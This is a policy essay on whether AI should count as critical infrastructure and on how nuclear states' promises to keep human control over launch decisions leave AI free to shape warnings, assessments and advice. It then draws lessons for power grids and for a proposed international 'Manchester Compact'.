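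*The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, expects the government to eventually treat at least the most advanced models as critical infrastructure. It could do so through a new sector or an existing one, such as information technology. Hayden also predicts that agencies will fight over which one leads.

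ARI wants CISA to lead, but the agency has lost about a third of its staff under President Trump and reduced its help to infrastructure operators, according to *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026). The White House also left CISA out of its AI task force. Experts interviewed for *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) said the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. If the lead agency lacked enough staff, designation would give AI companies little practical help.

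Designation would also do little to limit what AI can control. Its purpose is to keep AI running, but a grid operator also needs to supply power when AI stops or gives a wrong answer. Federal protection for AI suppliers might make the operator less willing to pay for manual controls and trained staff. The government could counter that by requiring power and water companies to show, in regular drills, that they can run essential services without AI.

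## How the limit on AI in nuclear launch decisions has held

Rival governments have publicly accepted one access limit on AI: people must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists statements along these lines from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, the five nuclear powers that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises, and from India and Pakistan. No evidence has emerged that any state lets AI order a launch. But AI is already entering the earlier stages, where much of what leads a president to that decision happens.

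### What governments have promised

| Commitment | Wording | Force | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | National strategy | How AI may shape what political leaders are told |
| Britain, France and the US, August 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Joint paper for an NPT conference | Which actions are critical |
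| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Affirmation by two leaders | Every step except the decision |
| US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 | "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Statement of policy in a statute | The warnings and advice the President receives |
| UN General Assembly, December 2025 | "human control and oversight is maintained over command, control and communications systems" | Non-binding resolution | What control and oversight mean, and who would check |

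The August 2022 promise goes further than the one by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping because it mentions "informing" decisions, which covers the reports a leader reads before deciding. But each government can decide for itself whether an AI summary of radar data, for example, is "critical". The Biden–Xi statement marked progress, since China had not joined a similar pledge at a summit in Seoul two months earlier. Sixty of the 100 countries at the summit adopted that pledge, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024).

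The American law is harder to undo than a statement in a strategy document, because only Congress can repeal it. However, a president who followed an AI system's advice without question would still comply with the principle quoted above, as long as people carried out the order.

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) has the broadest wording, and no nuclear-armed state voted for it. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

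Speaking also for Britain and the United States, France objected in its *Explanation of vote* (2025) that the text did not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits. In the same paragraph, it repeated the three governments' 2022 promise. Russia thought it premature for the General Assembly to discuss the subject before the nuclear powers had, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore research school. The nuclear powers seem willing to accept a limit that they word and interpret themselves, but not one that other countries could use to question them.

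The American promise has survived a change of president. In May 2026 the Trump administration said it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the President's decisions. But the principle has also had setbacks. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) points out that the first draft of a US-led declaration on military AI in 2023 included human control of nuclear weapons, but the published version does not.

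The limit has also required these states to give up very little. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that leaders, particularly authoritarian ones, don't want to hand the launch decision to anyone else. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, has the authority to order a launch. Soviet engineers in the 1980s considered a fully automatic system that would retaliate if an attack had killed the country's leaders, but they instead built Perimeter, which left the final step to officers in a bunker. The agreement on nuclear launches is therefore weak evidence that states would give up a use of AI that they want.

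### The steps before and after the decision

Nuclear command is a chain of steps, and a person who controls one of them does not necessarily control the rest.

| Step | What happens | How AI could take part |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Satellites and radar detect a possible launch | Filter out false missile tracks |
| Assessment | Officers judge whether the attack is real | Combine sensor data with intelligence reports |
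| Advice | Commanders give the leader a set of options | Suggest targets or rank responses |
| Decision | The leader chooses | Make the choice, which the promises rule out |
| Transmission | Coded orders go to crews, who carry them out | Protect the network from intruders |

Suppose an AI system reports with 97% confidence that 12 missiles are approaching. A second system predicts that they will hit a missile base, and a third lists three possible responses, with a counterattack first. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and less from a nearby submarine, so the president may have under ten minutes to decide. If the president picks the first option, a human has made the decision, which fully complies with the Biden–Xi statement, but AI systems supplied the warning, the predicted target and the options.

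The last step has the strongest human safeguards. Under the American two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon, and each of the two people present must be able to recognise a wrong act by the other. In the underground centres that control land-based missiles, two officers must turn their keys together, and an immediate launch normally requires a second centre's crew to do the same. This is one of the oldest forms of divided control, and it protects well against a rogue officer or a thief.

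The two-officer check does not protect against a mistaken president. In the United States, the president can order a launch without anyone else's agreement. The officers verify that the order is authentic but do not judge whether it is wise. If a false AI assessment misled the president, both officers could do their jobs correctly and still start a war. Requiring a second official's approval would add little protection if that official relied on the same assessment as the president.

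### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites signalled that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the warning centre near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He told them it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had registered on the satellites as the flare of rocket engines.

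Petrov later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles. He also did not fully trust the new warning system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launch, but he admitted afterwards that he had not been sure. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, relations with the United States were very bad, and Soviet leaders were expecting the worst. Petrov stopped a false report from reaching them, but his superiors might have rejected the warning anyway, so nobody can say that he alone prevented a war.

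Petrov worked at the assessment step, so the Soviet Union could have replaced him with an AI system without breaking the promise that Biden and Xi made 41 years later. The August 2022 wording would probably have required a human in his role, because his report was plainly critical to informing a decision.

AI might have prevented the alarm. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, describes how a system could compare the heat from a suspected launch with records of earlier launches, or detect a faulty sensor. Such checks might have identified the sunlight. But Petrov also used his knowledge of what an American attack would probably look like, which was not in the satellite data. An AI system could apply the same reasoning if its designers had thought of it. They would have trouble testing whether it did so reliably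 because, as RSIS notes, there is little data for training or judging AI in nuclear command.

### When people trust the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's advice over one's own judgement. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested it in an experiment published in 2024 with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After they gave a first answer, some received advice from a human analyst or an AI system, which the researchers described as either thoroughly tested or less so, and could then change their answer.

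People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the results don't show how a trained missile officer would behave. Horowitz and Kahn measured what people already knew and didn't train them, so the experiment can't show that training stops people from trusting AI too much. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) proposes that the United States and China each expand training for commanders. That is still reasonable, but the experiment is a reason to test whether a short course makes officers more careful or only more confident.

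Trained crews have made this kind of mistake. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The computer had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile, and the crew had about a minute to respond. The human in the loop, an officer, approved the shot.

Trusting a more accurate machine too much can cancel out its benefit. Suppose a warning system produces ten false alarms a year and officers catch 95% of them, so an average of 0.5 a year get through. An AI filter then cuts the false alarms to two a year, but the officers come to trust it and catch only 60% of the remaining ones. The average that get through rises to 0.8 a year. To find out whether a filter helps, a military has to test the officers and the software together.

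### How far AI has moved in

Accounts from 2026 differ on how far this has gone. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) think nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is more interested in AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They do, however, report progress on using AI to protect nuclear command networks from cyber attack.

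The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September, describes AI's role in nuclear operations as "an emerging reality". It lists intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support among the uses that could affect how leaders interpret a warning. Kimball reports that the commander of American nuclear forces told Congress in March that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission because it helps staff make sense of large streams of data.

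Much of this disagreement is about what counts as nuclear. A tool that analyses satellite images for a conventional war can also supply information that a president sees in a nuclear crisis. Scharre and Depp would class the tool as intelligence analysis, while the Nuclear Threat Initiative looks at its possible effect on a nuclear decision. For an access limit, the effect matters more than the category, because a false report is just as misleading if the tool was meant for conventional war.

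For the warning step, Agahi mostly describes projects rather than finished systems. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force to filter out false missile tracks using an object's speed, shape and altitude. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. Existing warning systems are partly automated, but people still interpret their output.

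In the 2026 war against Iran, the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets much faster. A strike on 28 February hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi cites the strike as an example of the danger of relying on AI-generated assessments without properly checking the intelligence behind them.

Less is known about other countries. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) says that AI improves China's command and surveillance, and that Chinese experts worry it could weaken deterrence, speed up escalation and lead to the use of nuclear weapons.

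### Reviews, firebreaks and shared definitions

The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed country to carry out fail-safe reviews, which are regular, independent examinations of how nuclear weapons and related systems could lead to accidental or unauthorised use. The United States completed one in 1992. Earlier reviewers could generally assume that a system would behave as designed and could be tested adequately. With AI, reviewers would have to question both assumptions. They would also have to trace where AI enters nuclear decision-making, including through intelligence tools bought for other purposes.

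A review is the easiest of these proposals to adopt because a country can conduct it alone and keep the findings secret. But keeping them secret means its rivals learn nothing about the result.

Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, proposes "firebreaks", barriers in command systems that block any step towards nuclear use without human approval. He would keep AI that assists with early warning physically disconnected from launch authority, and would not let AI-assisted software choose nuclear targets. The air gap would stop a faulty program from sending a launch order, but the program could still alarm a president. Kimball's ban on target selection would partly address that risk because it applies to the advice leaders receive. He also wants countries to abandon plans for prompt retaliation, which would give leaders more time to question a warning.

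In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) also proposes independent audits and regular reports by military officials on their use of AI. Russia, China and the United States would first have to agree on what they were reporting. Russia has opposed putting the phrase "meaningful human control" into international agreements, on the grounds that international law does not define it. According to Modern Diplomacy, Chinese experts had begun to define the phrase, but their American counterparts did not use it.

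Unofficial talks have made slow progress on this. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have convened experts since 2019, and each side keeps a glossary so that the other knows what it means by its terms. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) gained nine terms in March 2025 and one in January 2026. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (September 2026) pairs an American and a Chinese author on what the two countries could do about acceptable uses of AI in national security. Such work can help prepare for an agreement, but its participants can't commit either government.

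Official talks had not followed by the spring. China raised AI when Xi met Donald Trump in October 2025, but the two sides did not discuss it in depth or hold further meetings on it, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. CNAS suggested starting with working-level talks on AI in nuclear operations. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) offers a possible agenda, in which nuclear states would identify which features of AI systems they find destabilising. They could do that without first agreeing on a definition of human control.

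### Why nobody can check the promise

Countries can count one another's missile silos in satellite images, but those images don't show what software a command system runs. A country could also install a different model within hours of an inspection. Letting a rival read the code would help the rival attack the system, and RSIS notes that nuclear states have consistently been reluctant to disclose details of their command systems.

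Even full access to the software would not show whether people were in control. Suppose two countries use identical programs and require an officer to approve every assessment. Both would pass an inspection of their equipment, even if one country's officer spent five minutes comparing each assessment with radar data and the other's approved it in five seconds.

Because of these difficulties, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) favours limits that states impose on themselves. Every nuclear state has its own reasons to avoid an accidental launch, so a self-imposed limit at the decision step may well hold without inspectors. States have less incentive to limit AI at the warning step, where a government that fears falling behind may want AI to save it a few minutes. Some physical barriers would be easier to verify than software, since an inspector could confirm that no cable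 connected a warning computer to the launch network. However, the state would have to reveal part of its network's layout, and it could add a cable after the inspection.

### From launch orders to power grids

Civilian systems lack several conditions that made the nuclear promise easy. Nine governments control all nuclear weapons, and none has a commercial reason to automate their use. Thousands of companies run power grids, hospitals and banks, and many would save money by letting AI act alone. An officer who doubts a missile warning can usually wait for more evidence, particularly if the country's submarines could retaliate after an attack. Grid operators often can't wait, and they make switching decisions all the time, whereas a nuclear state may never have to make a launch decision.

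Power grids share one problem with nuclear launch: a rule that reserves the final decision for a human doesn't cover the steps before it. Requiring an engineer to approve any order to disconnect a city protects the city much less if the engineer sees only an AI system's account of the fault. Checking the AI against other evidence, as CISA and its partners recommend, would help. This is easier to enforce in a power company than in a missile bunker, because a regulator can read the company's logs, measure how long approvals take and insert false recommendations to see how many the staff reject.

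### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed extending the principle of human control to all AI. He wants countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
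- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The third guardrail would add a check by outsiders, which the nuclear promises lack. The first guardrail is much vaguer than its nuclear counterpart. It describes a good outcome without naming any system that AI must stay out of or any action that a person must take, so a government could sign it and change nothing. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and these could supply the missing detail.

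The G20 includes all five of the NPT's nuclear powers, but its declarations are not legally binding. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that the plan needs the United States and China on board. Recent votes are discouraging. The United States supported a general UN resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed a similar one in 2025, saying it risked leading to centralised global control of the technology (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). In November 2026, opposition from the United States, Russia and other large arms producers weakened an agreement on autonomous weapons (CNA, 2026, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*). Britain voted against the UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, so it may have to explain why other countries should accept outside checks on their AI when it would not accept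 them on its own nuclear systems.
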